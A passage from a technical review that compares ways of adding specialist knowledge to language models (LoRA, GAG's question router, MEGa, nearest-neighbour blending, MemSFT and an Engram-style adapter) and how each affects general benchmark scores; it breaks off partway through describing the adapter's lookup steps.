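Some always-active add-ons do little damage to general ability, even without special care in training. Hou and Wang trained rank-32 LoRAs for Qwen3-4B on 1,000 examples, at the usual learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and with three seeds. The news LoRA raised news accuracy from 85.14% to 90.15%, and the medical-exam LoRA raised medical accuracy from 53.65% to 57.10%. Neither lost as much as two points on any general test, and the average loss on the three tests scored by accuracy was about half a point.

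The starting values of the trained weights can matter as much as the pace of training. In the same experiments, Hou and Wang tried PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts its trained tables from the strongest directions in the original weights. Training on news raised news accuracy to 88.79% but lowered accuracy on school science questions from 88.99% to 19.88%. This was a single run, and PiSSA may need gentler settings than the other methods.

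There is strong evidence that LoRA and prompt tuning often reduce general ability when trained only for specialist accuracy. Three groups, using different data and tests, found losses on Qwen3 models, and one of them also found losses on a Llama model. These results do not show that the loss is unavoidable. The best documented compromise for a large specialist gain is the biology LoRA at 60% strength, which narrowly misses a one-point margin. None of these studies tuned an always-on LoRA for both specialist gain and retention of general ability, over several seeds, and then compared it with a selective method at the same specialist score.

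Such tuning would protect only the abilities the operator tests. For example, an operator who tuned the news LoRA for Qwen3-8B on medical and science questions alone would have missed the 27-point loss on legal reasoning.

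## Does choosing per question whether to inject prevent the loss?

Specialist knowledge can disturb a general answer only if it is active while the model writes that answer, so an operator can try to keep it switched off until a question needs it. Li and colleagues built GAG to do this, and it averaged 42.35% on the six general sets, against 42.16% for Qwen3-8B alone. Nearly all of that result is due to the router, which kept the specialist knowledge away from almost every general question, so the score shows little about the harm the knowledge does when the router lets it through.

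### How GAG turns a small model's knowledge into vectors

GAG's small specialist models are copies of Qwen3-1.7B, each trained further on questions and answers from one field. When the router sends a question to one of them, it writes a background passage, as in the stress test. GAG discards the passage but keeps the small model's hidden state, the numbers that pass between its layers as it writes. A projector, a network with two layers of weights, then converts the hidden state into the vectors that go into Qwen3-8B's prompt.

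In the first version of the paper, GAG made one vector from the hidden state at the passage's last token. In the current version, it makes four vectors. Either way, the vectors take up far less of the prompt than the passage would.

Li and colleagues first train the small model on specialist questions, 38,277 for immunology and 3,661 for materials. They then freeze both models and adjust only the projector to raise the probability that Qwen3-8B assigns to the reference answer.

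The small model's specialist training and the projector's training both matter. In the first version, the full system reached a BERTScore of 69.72 on immunology questions when every question took the immunology route. The score was 57.14 when the small model had no specialist training and 55.64 when the projector was untrained. Qwen3-8B alone scored 56.12.

### How the router chooses

GAG's router needs no training. It first embeds the question, meaning it turns the question into one vector, by running it through a frozen Qwen3-1.7B, averaging the vectors from the last layer, and scaling the result to length 1. Questions on similar subjects should get vectors that point in similar directions.

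To set up the router, Li and colleagues embed up to 10,000 earlier questions for each route. They group the vectors with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters and finds the centre of each. Each route keeps 32 of these centres, called prototypes. General questions have their own route, on which GAG injects nothing.

For a new question $x$ with vector $e(x)$, the score of route $i$ is its best match among that route's prototypes $p_{i,c}$, and the question goes to the route with the highest score:

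$$s_i(x)=\max_{c}\; e(x)\cdot p_{i,c},\qquad r(x)=\arg\max_i\, s_i(x).$$

Because all the vectors have length 1, the dot product $e(x)\cdot p_{i,c}$ is the cosine of the angle between the two. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

In this made-up example, each vector has two numbers and each route has two prototypes. The last two columns give the cosines for two questions.

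| Prototype | Vector | "Who developed the first polio vaccine?" (0.60, 0.80) | "How does a polio vaccine work?" (0.47, 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General: films and television | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| General: history of science | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Immunology: immune cells | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Immunology: vaccine design | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The question about who developed the vaccine goes to the general route, by 0.96 to 0.94. The question about how it works goes to immunology, by 0.98 to 0.90. Sending the second question to immunology is a false activation, because a large general model can explain how a polio vaccine works without help.

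The rule has no threshold to tune, which Li and colleagues count as an advantage. But without a threshold, the rule always picks a route, however poor the match. A request to translate a poem may resemble none of the prototypes, but it still goes to the route with the closest one.

### Results with the router on

The table shows how many of the 1,135 questions in each general set each model answered correctly, calculated from the published percentages. GAG had both its immunology and materials modules loaded.

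| Set | Bare Qwen3-8B | GAG | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | 693 | 697 | +4 |
| HotpotQA | 326 | 331 | +5 |
| Natural Questions | 399 | 397 | −2 |
| TriviaQA | 617 | 608 | −9 |
| WebQuestions | 567 | 571 | +4 |
| PopQA | 269 | 280 | +11 |
| Total of 6,810 | 2,871 | 2,884 | +13 |

GAG's lead of 13 answers is 0.19 points, well within the range of chance.

In the first version, GAG produced large gains on specialist questions, raising Qwen3-8B's BERTScore from 56.12 to 69.17 in immunology and from 60.01 to 71.36 in materials. Both gains were larger than those from background text in the stress test.

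Li and colleagues also tested the router alone. It misrouted 4 of 1,135 general questions (99.65% correct), 7 of 1,135 immunology questions (99.38%) and 2 of 646 materials questions (99.69%).

They then added routes for aviation, law and mathematics one at a time, leaving the existing prototypes as they were.

| Routes | Misrouted general questions (of 1,135) | Accuracy over all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
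| General and immunology | 4 | 99.78 |
| With materials | 4 | 99.55 |
| With aviation | 6 | 99.63 |
| With law | 6 | 99.71 |
| With mathematics | 6 | 99.72 |

Overall accuracy rose after the third route because the new fields were easy to recognise. The router made no mistakes on the aviation and law questions and three on the mathematics questions. But adding a field can only make routing worse for general questions, because some may match the new prototypes and be routed away from the general route, while none can be moved back to it. Two extra errors in three additions is a slow decline, but an operator with dozens of fields would need to measure it again.

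### From misrouted questions to lost points

The false activation rate, $f$, is the share of general questions that the router sends to a specialist route. Let $d$ be the average loss on those questions, in points. All other general questions get the bare model's answer and lose nothing. If the bare model scores $B$ on both groups, the score with the router is

$$(1-f)\,B+f\,(B-d)=B-f\,d,$$

so the expected loss is $f\times d$. If the two groups have different base scores, the $B$ terms still cancel and the loss is the same.

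In the three-route test, $f$ was 4 in 1,135, or 0.35%. The paper gives no value of $d$ for GAG's vectors. If $d$ were 16.7 points, the amount Qwen3-8B lost in the stress test with immunology text, the expected loss would be 0.06 points, and it would reach one point if $f$ rose to 6%.

The 6% figure depends on a number taken from text injection, and vectors may do more or less damage than text. The table repeats the calculation with the losses that Li and colleagues measured for other always-on methods on the same questions.

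| False activation rate | Loss with LoRA's $d$ (4.4) | Loss with BLADE's $d$ (8.2) | Loss with the stress test's $d$ (16.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 6% | 0.27 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.89 | 1.64 | 3.33 |

A misrouted question can lose at most one right answer, so the loss can't exceed the misrouting rate $f$. With four errors in 1,135 questions, the one-sided 95% upper bound on $f$ is about 0.8%. On questions like those in the six sets, GAG should therefore pass a one-point regression margin even if its injected vectors made every answer they affected wrong.

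### Few general questions met the injector

The general score gives little information about the injection method, because at a false activation rate of 0.35%, only about 24 of the 6,810 general questions would have received specialist vectors. The other 6,786 or so would have gone to the unmodified Qwen3-8B, with the same prompt as in the baseline run.

The changes in the results table are mostly noise from sampling the answers. The number of correct PopQA answers rose by 11, although the router would have misrouted only about four of the questions.

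Li and colleagues changed the injector from one vector to four between the two versions of the paper, yet the scores on all six general sets are identical to two decimal places. A fresh run with sampled answers would almost certainly have changed at least one score. They may have carried the scores over from the first version, or they may have fixed the random seed so that the bare model repeated its answers. In either case, the scores do not test the new injector.

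Li and colleagues could easily measure $d$ by asking the 6,810 general questions again with the router off and the immunology module always on. They did switch the router off to find the best layer for reading the small model's hidden state, but they scored those runs only on immunology questions. Neither the main results nor the appendices report a run on general questions with the router off and the module always on.

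The closest evidence comes from the untrained projector, which in effect gave Qwen3-8B a meaningless vector. With that vector, the model scored 0.48 points lower on immunology questions than the bare model. That suggests a single stray vector does little harm, but BERTScore is insensitive, and a trained vector is more likely to steer the answer. The projector was trained to produce vectors that change Qwen3-8B's answers as effectively as possible, and its training included no general questions.

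A false activation in GAG injects vectors and also changes the prompt. Only the specialist routes use the template that presents Qwen3-8B as an expert. An extra run with this template and no vectors would separate the two effects.

### The rivals had no router

GAG kept its general score, while LoRA, prompt tuning and BLADE all lost several points. But Li and colleagues used routing to decide per question whether to inject GAG's vectors, and kept the other methods active on every question. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of using vectors from a small expert model instead of LoRA weights.

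GAG's router reads only the question, so an operator could put it in front of a LoRA and skip the $BAx$ term on general questions. At the same 0.35% misrouting rate, the LoRA's expected loss would fall from 4.44 points to 0.02. Its general average would then be about 42.14%, and the large gap to GAG would disappear.

Routed LoRA was already an established idea. For example, *Adaptive Minds* (2025) describes a system in which the base model picks a specialist LoRA for each question, based on the question and short descriptions of the LoRAs. *LoRAWeaver* (2026) divides such methods into those that fix one mixture of LoRAs in advance, those that train a router, and those that compute a choice for each question without training. GAG's router would fit best in the last group, although it needs example questions.

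A fair test would run GAG, LoRA and prompt tuning with and without the router. With the router, all three would probably have almost the same general score, so they would have to be compared on their specialist scores. Without it, the general scores would show which method does the least damage per false activation, which matters most to an operator whose router makes many mistakes.

### Questions the router has not faced

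The router's accuracy on general questions was measured only on short factual questions. The 1,135 test questions come from the same six sets that supplied the general scores, with 183 to 196 from each. The specialist questions are about vaccine adjuvants, catalysts, aviation, housing law and school mathematics, few of which are likely to come up in a quiz.

The question sets may also differ in style. An immunology question in the paper asks how the "Fullerenol-Env complex" compares with "naked Env" in producing a certain immune response, while a school mathematics problem is a short story with numbers in it. Each specialist route has questions from a single source, so the router could succeed partly by recognising the source.

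Li and colleagues describe the general prototypes as clusters of past questions but do not say which questions. If those questions came from the same six sets, the test covered only a type of question familiar to the router. Users of a real assistant also ask it to write code, draft letters and summarise reports. Thirty-two prototypes have to represent everything outside the specialist fields, and nobody has reported how often GAG's router mistakes such requests for immunology questions.

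In *LoRA on the Go*, Lee, Das and colleagues (2025) expect another system that selects LoRAs by comparing embeddings to make worse choices when inputs differ greatly from the data used to train its embedding model, as with questions in other languages. GAG uses a general embedding model without this special training, but its prototypes can leave similar gaps in coverage.

General questions that lie close to the specialist field are the most likely to go wrong, as in the polio example. Suppose that 20% of the general questions put to a hospital assistant concern everyday health, and that the router sends 30% of these to immunology. If it misroutes 0.35% of the rest, the overall false activation rate is

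$$0.20\times 0.30+0.80\times 0.0035=6.3\%,$$

and the expected loss, with the borrowed 16.7 points, is just over one point. The value of $d$ could be quite different for such questions. An immunology model may know a good deal about everyday vaccines, so its vectors might do no harm or even help. They might also do more harm than they would to a question about television, because Qwen3-8B could find a wrong hint about vaccines more plausible.

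Neither route suits a question that needs both immunology and general knowledge, such as "Which company developed this adjuvant, and who runs it now?" On the general route, the model answers without the specialist knowledge, and on the immunology route, the injected vectors are present while the model recalls the chief executive's name. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in GAG, which assumes that each question belongs mainly to one field and usually injects knowledge from only one specialist field even when a question needs two.

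Choosing per question is also harder in conversations because, as Lee and colleagues point out, users move between unrelated tasks without marking where one ends. A follow-up such as "Is it safe for children?" could refer to a vaccine or a film, and a router that embeds only the latest message can't distinguish the two. It would need the earlier messages too, but those could bias its choice towards the previous subject when the user asks an unrelated question.

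*Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) reports separate tests for tasks inside, partly outside, and wholly outside the add-ons' fields. The same division would suit GAG's router, with everyday medical questions in the partly outside group.

### MEGa: a separate LoRA for each memory

*Memorization and Knowledge Injection in Gated LLMs* (Pan, Hahami and colleagues, 2025) describes MEGa, a system that routes questions among much smaller pieces of knowledge. Each piece, called a memory, is a paragraph of about 42 words. Some describe events in the life of an invented person, and others come from Wikipedia articles on events of 2024. The base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had almost no knowledge of either.

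MEGa trains a separate rank-128 LoRA for each paragraph and stores an embedding of the paragraph as its key, $K_i$. For a question $q$ with embedding $f(q)$, it compares the question with all the keys and computes a weight $g_i$ for each LoRA:

$$g_i=\frac{e^{\beta f(q)\cdot K_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta f(q)\cdot K_j}},\qquad h=Wx+\sum_i g_i\,B_iA_i x.$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the best match. The weights always add up to 1, so MEGa has no setting that leaves the base model unchanged. Even a question about astronomy activates some mixture of the stored memories.

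Pan and colleagues gave the model 50 paragraphs one after another and then tested it on questions about them. They checked its general ability with four MMLU subjects (abstract algebra, anatomy, astronomy and business ethics). The table shows average percentages over 20 runs, each with different paragraphs.

| System | Invented person: memory questions | Invented person: MMLU | Wikipedia: memory questions | Wikipedia: MMLU |
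|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 0.13 | 62.56 | 8.17 | 62.56 |
| MEGa | 72.53 | 61.75 | 78.03 | 61.99 |
| LoRAs merged one after another | 0.80 | 47.94 | 0.53 | 46.88 |
| Full fine-tuning, one paragraph after another | 12.60 | 55.65 | 17.90 | 56.28 |
| Full fine-tuning on all 50 together | 54.77 | 60.62 | 76.87 | 60.90 |

MEGa lost 0.81 and 0.57 points on MMLU, while merging the LoRAs into the model one by one lost 14.62 and 15.68. Unlike Li and colleagues, Pan and colleagues compared gated LoRAs with ungated ones. But the merged version differs in more than the missing gate, because it adds all 50 changes to the model's weights, whereas MEGa's gating weights allow at most the equivalent of one.

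Full fine-tuning without a gate lost 1.94 and 1.66 points on MMLU when the model learned all 50 paragraphs together, compared with about 7 and 6 when it learned them one after another. Much of the 15-point loss may therefore come from learning the paragraphs in sequence. A single LoRA trained on all 50 together would have been the best comparison, but Pan and colleagues do not report one.

In the formula, MEGa has a false activation rate of 100% and a $d$ below one point. Its additions are always present but do little harm on general questions, probably because each LoRA learned only one short paragraph. MEGa is therefore not evidence that a router can keep specialist knowledge out. The four MMLU subjects also contain fewer than 500 questions, too few to rule out a loss of two or three points on other general questions.

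MEGa's errors in choosing a memory are more relevant to GAG. The best-matching key was the right one for 85.0% of questions about the invented people and 87.8% of questions about Wikipedia events. MEGa chose among 50 memories and GAG among at most six routes, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But Pan and colleagues found that the close resemblance between paragraphs about the same person made the choice harder, and that a better embedding model reduced the errors. Separating immunology from general medicine is more like MEGa's problem than like telling catalysts from quiz questions.

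### Gates that can refuse

GAG's specialist routes and MEGa's memories are both selected for being the closest match. Lee and colleagues use a different signal, but their system also has no way to tell when the bare model would do better. It measures how strongly each of 260 LoRAs responds to the question, then blends the 20 strongest. With Llama-3.1-8B, this raised average accuracy on eight reasoning tasks from 27.3% to 38.3%, but lowered it on one of them, counting objects, from 35.3% to 27.3%.

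Some older methods can answer without using any added knowledge. They come from model editing, which tries to correct individual facts in a trained model. SERAC (2022) stored corrections outside the frozen model and used a classifier to decide whether any of them applied to a question. If none did, the frozen model answered alone. GRACE (2023) gave each stored correction a radius, beyond which it had no effect.

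*Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a store of facts that an operator can extend without training. For each question, the system retrieves the stored fact that matches best, even when the store doesn't contain the fact needed. A small classifier therefore estimates the probability that the retrieved answer is correct, and the system doesn't use the answer if this probability is below a threshold.

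The classifier uses the quality of the match, its lead over the next best match, the words the two questions share, and whether the closest matches agree on an answer. It also uses the probability the model gives to the start of the retrieved answer. GAG's router uses no such signal from Qwen3-8B, so it can't account for whether the base model can already answer the question.

GAG could use a simpler version of such a gate, in which the router chooses a specialist route only if that route's score exceeds the general score by a minimum margin. In the polio example, a margin of 0.1 would keep both questions on the general route, since immunology leads by only 0.08 on the second.

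A minimum lead would also exclude some immunology questions that would have benefited from the added knowledge. If the rule wrongly rejected 5% of immunology questions, the average specialist score would fall by about 5% of GAG's 13-point gain, or 0.65 points. The operator could choose the minimum by measuring both kinds of error on everyday medical questions and immunology questions, where the two routes are hardest to tell apart.

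## Can a second model contribute only where it is needed?

GAG's router chooses once per question, so it has no good option for an answer that needs specialist knowledge in a few words and general ability in the rest. MemSFT, which Wang and colleagues presented in July 2026, chooses at every token. With Qwen3-14B, it raised the biology score from 6.64 to 42.92 without lowering the general average. No fixed blend of the same two models did both. The choice was probably easy, though, because text from two of the three fields they tested looks very unlike ordinary text.

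### Blending two predictions

In MemSFT, the frozen model and a specialist model, called the memory, read the same text at the same time, and the system blends their probabilities for the next token:

$$p_t=(1-\lambda_t)\,p_{\text{base},t}+\lambda_t\,p_{\text{mem},t}.$$

The subscript $t$ marks the position in the answer, because the memory's weight $\lambda_t$ can change from one token to the next.

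In this made-up example, the right answer to a legal question is "Section 86 applies", and each word counts as one token. The table gives the probability of the right word at each step.

| Word | Frozen model | Legal model | Blend, $\lambda=0.5$ throughout | $\lambda$ chosen per word | Blend with that $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section | 60% | 70% | 65% | 0.20 | 62% |
| 86 | 10% | 70% | 40% | 0.95 | 67% |
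| applies | 80% | 30% | 55% | 0.05 | 77.5% |
| Whole answer | 4.8% | 14.7% | 14.3% | | 32.2% |

The last row multiplies the three probabilities. An even blend makes the number more likely and the verb less likely, and is no better overall than the legal model alone. A varying $\lambda$ takes the number from the legal model and the verb from the frozen one.

### Nearest-neighbour language models

The blending formula comes from nearest-neighbour language models, which Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Generalization through Memorization*. They ran a frozen model over a collection of text. At every position they stored the vector $k_i$ that the model had computed for the preceding text, together with the token $v_i$ that came next. For a new text $x$ with vector $f(x)$, the system finds the 1,024 stored vectors nearest to $f(x)$. Each one adds weight to the token that followed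 it, and nearer ones add more:

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\sum_{i:\,v_i=y} e^{-d(k_i,\,f(x))},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the vectors. The system then blends $p_{\text{kNN}}$ with the frozen model's prediction, using one $\lambda$ for every token.

Changing the store adapts the model to a new field without any training. Khandelwal and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on books, and adding a store of books cut this to 20.47. The best $\lambda$ was 0.65 with the store of books and 0.25 with a store of the model's own training text.

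Using the same $\lambda$ at every position can make many predictions worse even when it improves the average. He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) found in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* that the store gave the right token at least as much probability as the model did at only 39% of positions. Blending made the prediction worse at the other 61%. In *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023), blending helped on 42% of tokens. When the system wrote longer passages, human judges preferred the plain model's text 51% of the time.

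A store from the wrong field does more harm. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, attached a store of mathematics textbooks to Llama-2-7B. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.63 to 11.33. It lost 2.0 points on Natural Questions and 1.5 on HotpotQA, although $\lambda$ was at most 0.3. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B lost 0.6 points or less on each question set. A store built largely from general text, including Wikipedia, did not help Llama-2-7B on Natural Questions, whose answers come from Wikipedia.

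He and colleagues had already tried to fix this by letting a small network set $\lambda$ at each token. They trained it to maximise

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log p(w_t)-a\,\lambda_t\big],$$

where $w_t$ is the token that actually came next and $T$ is the number of tokens. The first term favours whatever $\lambda$ makes the right token more probable. The second charges for using the store, at a rate $a$, so $\lambda$ stays near zero where the store adds little. Skipping the half of the searches with the lowest $\lambda$ nearly doubled the speed and left perplexity at 16.67, against 16.65 with every search.

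*You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* (2022) sets the weight $\lambda$ according to how closely the stored text matches the current context. *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models* (2024) instead selects one of several models to generate each token.

### From a store to a memory model

A nearest-neighbour store is large and slow to search. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Decoder*, replaced it with a small language model trained to imitate its predictions. For each position in the specialist text, the training loss is

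$$\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{kNN}}\,\|\,p_{\text{mem}}\big)+(1-\beta)\big[-\log p_{\text{mem}}(w_t)\big].$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the small model's probabilities are from the store's. The other term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. The store's probabilities cover several plausible continuations at each position, whereas ordinary training uses only the one that occurred. After training, the operator can discard the store.

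Cao and colleagues concluded that their memory preserves general ability, because a GPT-2 model's average score on nine language tasks rose from 67.45 to 69.79 with the memory attached. But they tuned the blending weight separately for each task, from 0.05 for judging customer reviews to 0.60 for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Someone running a general assistant can't do that, because they don't know in advance which task a user will bring. In addition, three-quarters of the average gain came from a single task.

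Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained much larger memories in *Memory Decoder at Scale*. They still used a fixed weight, which they tuned where a benchmark supplied validation data. Memories of 1.7 billion parameters for biology, law and finance raised the average specialist score of five Qwen3 models by at least 9 points. In the main experiments, however, they ran the general benchmarks with a memory trained on general text, so those scores don't show how a biology memory affects answers to general questions.

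### How MemSFT learns when to use the memory

Wang and colleagues built their store from the answers in the specialist training examples. For each answer token, they retrieved the 2,048 nearest entries, removed the token's own entry and used the rest as the memory's training target. The memory is a Qwen3-8B model. Because $\beta$ was between 0.1 and 0.3, ordinary next-token prediction made up most of the loss.

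They then froze both models and trained only the router, a network of about 1.1 to 1.2 million weights. At each token, the router computes $\lambda_t$ from both models' hidden states, the highest probability in each model's prediction, and how spread out each prediction is.

Each router trained on 15,336 general instruction examples plus specialist examples from one field, either 2,250 from biology, 6,000 from geoscience or 5,610 from law. As in He and colleagues' network, the loss includes a term that acts on $\lambda$, but here a high $\lambda$ raises the loss on general examples and lowers it on specialist ones. The router therefore learns partly to recognise where a text comes from, as well as which model predicts it better.

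Learning when to leave the frozen model's output unchanged takes far less general data than training a LoRA to preserve every ability. With a LoRA, 500,000 general examples only halved the loss of general abilities.

### Always-on and selective use compared

The clearest comparison keeps the same frozen Qwen3-14B and the same biology memory, and changes only how the system sets $\lambda$. The general score is the average of the same five tests used in the LoRA experiments.

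| Setting | Biology score | General average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B alone | 6.64 | 83.22 |
| Fixed $\lambda=0.1$ | 6.28 | 83.21 |
| Fixed $\lambda=0.2$ | 6.66 | 79.29 |
| Fixed $\lambda=0.3$ | 6.94 | 70.95 |
| Fixed $\lambda=0.5$ | 10.51 | 55.18 |
| Fixed $\lambda=0.7$ | 29.65 | 44.34 |
| Learned router | 42.92 | 83.62 |

A fixed $\lambda$ of 0.1 neither lowers the general average nor raises the biology score. At 0.7, the biology score rises by 23 points and the general average falls by 39. The learned router beats every fixed setting and the biology LoRA at 60% strength on both measures.

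The formula explains why a small fixed $\lambda$ barely helps in biology. The biology test always takes the most probable token. Suppose the memory gives the right token a probability $m$, the frozen model gives a wrong one a probability $q$, and each model gives the other's token almost none. The right token wins only if

$$m>\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\,q.$$

At $\lambda=0.1$ the memory's token needs nine times the probability of the frozen model's. At 0.7 it needs less than half.

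General ability suffers at much lower values of $\lambda$, and sampling may be one reason. Drawing a token at random from the blend is equivalent to drawing it from the memory with probability $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.2$, a model trained on biology answers would write about one token in five of a mathematical argument, or somewhat fewer when the settings favour likely tokens. The scores fit this explanation. At $\lambda=0.5$, the average on the three tests with sampled answers fell from 90.7 to 44.8, while the average on the two without sampling fell only from 72.0 to 70.8. The tests differ in other ways too, but the difference also appears between two similar tests. A sampled test of multiple-choice academic questions lost 29 points, while an unsampled test of Chinese exam questions lost one.

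An operator who never samples might therefore lose much less with a fixed blend than the table suggests. Scores on the two unsampled tests still fell by almost 10 points at $\lambda=0.7$, the only fixed setting at which the system learned much biology.

The router preserves general ability whichever specialist model it controls. Wang and colleagues replaced the memory with a Qwen3-8B trained on biology by ordinary fine-tuning, and trained a new router for it. This system had a general average of 83.81 and a biology score of 37.34. The original memory, which was trained to imitate the store, scored 5.6 points higher in biology but did not improve retention.

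### Results across model sizes and fields

Wang and colleagues reused the biology and geoscience memories with four Qwen3 models, training a new router for each model. They tested the legal memory only with Qwen3-14B. The geoscience score is the typical error in the predicted wave speeds, so lower is better.

| Field | Frozen model | General average, alone | General average, MemSFT | Specialist score, alone | Specialist score, MemSFT |
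|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Qwen3-8B | 80.56 | 81.15 | 5.07 | 42.84 |
| Biology | Qwen3-14B | 83.22 | 83.62 | 6.64 | 42.92 |
| Biology | Qwen3-32B | 85.39 | 85.33 | 6.25 | 42.82 |
| Biology | Qwen3-235B | 87.07 | 87.11 | 1.14 | 42.05 |
| Geoscience | Qwen3-8B | 80.56 | 81.13 | 103.07 | 0.47 |
| Geoscience | Qwen3-14B | 83.22 | 83.80 | 4.39 | 0.47 |
| Geoscience | Qwen3-32B | 85.39 | 85.41 | 1.40 | 0.47 |
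| Geoscience | Qwen3-235B | 87.07 | 87.22 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Law | Qwen3-14B | 83.22 | 83.79 | 49.83 | 56.47 |

The general average fell by at most 0.06 points, while every full-strength LoRA and every fully fine-tuned model in the same study lost at least 3.7 points. LLaMA2-13B, with a biology memory from its own model family, also barely changed, going from 33.74 to 33.80.

Most of the small gains come from one test, the multilingual questions on regional knowledge. Qwen3-14B's score on it rose from 60.9 to about 62.8 with all three memories, and by similar amounts with a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.1 to 0.3. Specialist knowledge is very unlikely to be the reason. Averaging two related models may help slightly on this test, or some detail of the set-up may have differed. On the other four tests, the average changed by at most 0.3 points for any model, so the retention result doesn't depend on this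 gain.

### Where the router used the memory

Wang and colleagues looked at $\lambda$ inside individual answers. In one geoscience answer, the model introduced its prediction in a sentence and then listed wave speeds by depth. The mean $\lambda$ was 0.20 for function words such as "at" and "the", 0.43 for technical terms, and 0.99 for the numbers in the prediction. The value of $\lambda$ can change abruptly, as when the words "starts at" got 0.18 and 0.12 and every digit of the speed that followed got at least 0.97.

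The router kept $\lambda$ low on two general questions even though they contained digits or medical words. When the model added up a series of whole numbers, the mean $\lambda$ on the numbers was 0.03. When it was asked which disorder makes people fall asleep uncontrollably during the day, the mean $\lambda$ was below 0.01 for both function words and content words. A per-question router might well go wrong on the second question, because it borders on biology. These are a few selected cases, so they can't show how often the router makes mistakes.

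### How hard was the choice?

In biology and geoscience, the memory seems to have generated almost all of the text that affected the scores. The biology score was between 42.05 and 42.92 with all four Qwen3 models, although the largest has nearly thirty times as many weights as the smallest. The geoscience error was 0.47 with all four. With the fine-tuned specialist, the biology score was 37.34, the same as a fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored when it answered alone.

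If the specialist supplies the whole result, choosing a model once per question would have been enough. A router like GAG's could send DNA questions to the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and everything else to the frozen Qwen3-14B. With accurate routing, that system would score about 37 in biology and 83.2 on general tests. Wang and colleagues compare their router only with fixed blends, so their results don't show how much choosing at every token helps. The best test would be questions that need both biological and general ability.

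DNA sequences and lists of wave speeds are easy to tell apart from ordinary text. The general tests cover mathematics, instructions and academic knowledge, which are common in general instruction data. The router therefore had to separate two groups of text that differ in obvious ways, and it had been trained on examples of both.

Law is the harder case, since legal questions and answers are mostly ordinary prose. MemSFT kept Qwen3-14B's general average there too, while the LoRA lowered it by 13.5 points. Their legal scores were nearly identical, at 56.47 for MemSFT and 56.45 for the LoRA. Within law, though, the router was less selective. About half of the average legal gain came from one of the 19 tasks, picking out names and other entities in legal text, where the score rose from 7.03 to 71.09. The system did worse than the bare model on six tasks. The largest drop was in calculating damages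 in criminal cases, where the score fell from 95.60 to 78.40.

A perfect router would have left that calculation to the frozen model. This one may have failed to do so partly because the signed term in the training loss favours a high $\lambda$ on every legal example, including those the frozen model already handles well. The router still limited the damage, since the fully fine-tuned model scored only 62.80 on the same task.

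### Shared tokens and a second model at every step

The formula adds the two models' probabilities for the same token, so both models must split text into the same tokens. LLaMA2-13B therefore needed its own memory. Wei and colleagues got around this limit for their fixed-weight memories by replacing the layers that read and write tokens, then continuing training with 20% of the usual training budget.

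The transfer worked much better for law than for biology. The legal memory raised Qwen3-8B's score by 9.24 points, and after the transfer it raised the scores of two OLMo models, from a different family, by 8.52 and 9.21. The biology memory raised Qwen3-8B's score by 15.20 points, but the OLMo models' scores by only 4.09 and 1.77. With the full training budget, the OLMo models' biology gains grew to 7.8 and 5.3.

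The memory also adds computation to every question. The router needs the memory's hidden state to set $\lambda$, so the memory has to run even when its output isn't used. Judging by the number of weights in use, an 8-billion-weight memory doubles the computation for Qwen3-8B. It adds 57% for Qwen3-14B and 36% for Qwen3-235B, which uses only 22 billion of its weights on each token. Cao and colleagues found that a 0.5-billion-weight memory made a 1.5-billion-weight model take 1.28 times as long. Running the two models in parallel on separate hardware would save time but not computation.

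A smaller memory can reduce the overhead. A memory of 1.7 billion weights raised Qwen3-14B's biology score to 30.38, achieving about two-thirds of the full gain while adding only 12% to the weights in use. The general average was at least 83.23 at every memory size that Wang and colleagues tried. An operator could also add a router that runs the memory only on questions that might need it.

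## Can a memory stay inactive on unfamiliar text?

MemSFT has to run a second model on every token to decide whether that model is needed. The Engram Adapter, which Hou and Wang presented in August 2026, uses a test that takes less compute: whether the last few tokens appeared together in the specialist training text. About a quarter of the tokens in unrelated text still triggered the memory. General scores nevertheless averaged 99.4% to 100.1% of the frozen model's, but the model learned less from the memory than from a LoRA. Another system, described at the end of this section, left about 98% of unrelated replies unchanged, but its stored facts were almost unusable.

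### A lookup table as an add-on

The design comes from Engram, a memory that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, builds into its models. According to *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary model uses several layers to identify what a familiar run of tokens, such as a person's name, refers to. Engram looks the run up in a table of vectors instead. DeepSeek trains the table together with the rest of the model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has such memories at two of its layers, according to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026).

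Hou and Wang attach the tables to a finished model and train only the add-on. At each position in the text, the adapter looks up three sequences: the last two tokens, the last three tokens, and the three tokens just before the current one. Each kind of sequence has four tables with 90,007 rows each, and each row holds a vector. The lookup then works as follows:

1. A hash function, which is a fixed piece of arithmetic, turns the sequence into one row number for each of its four tables.
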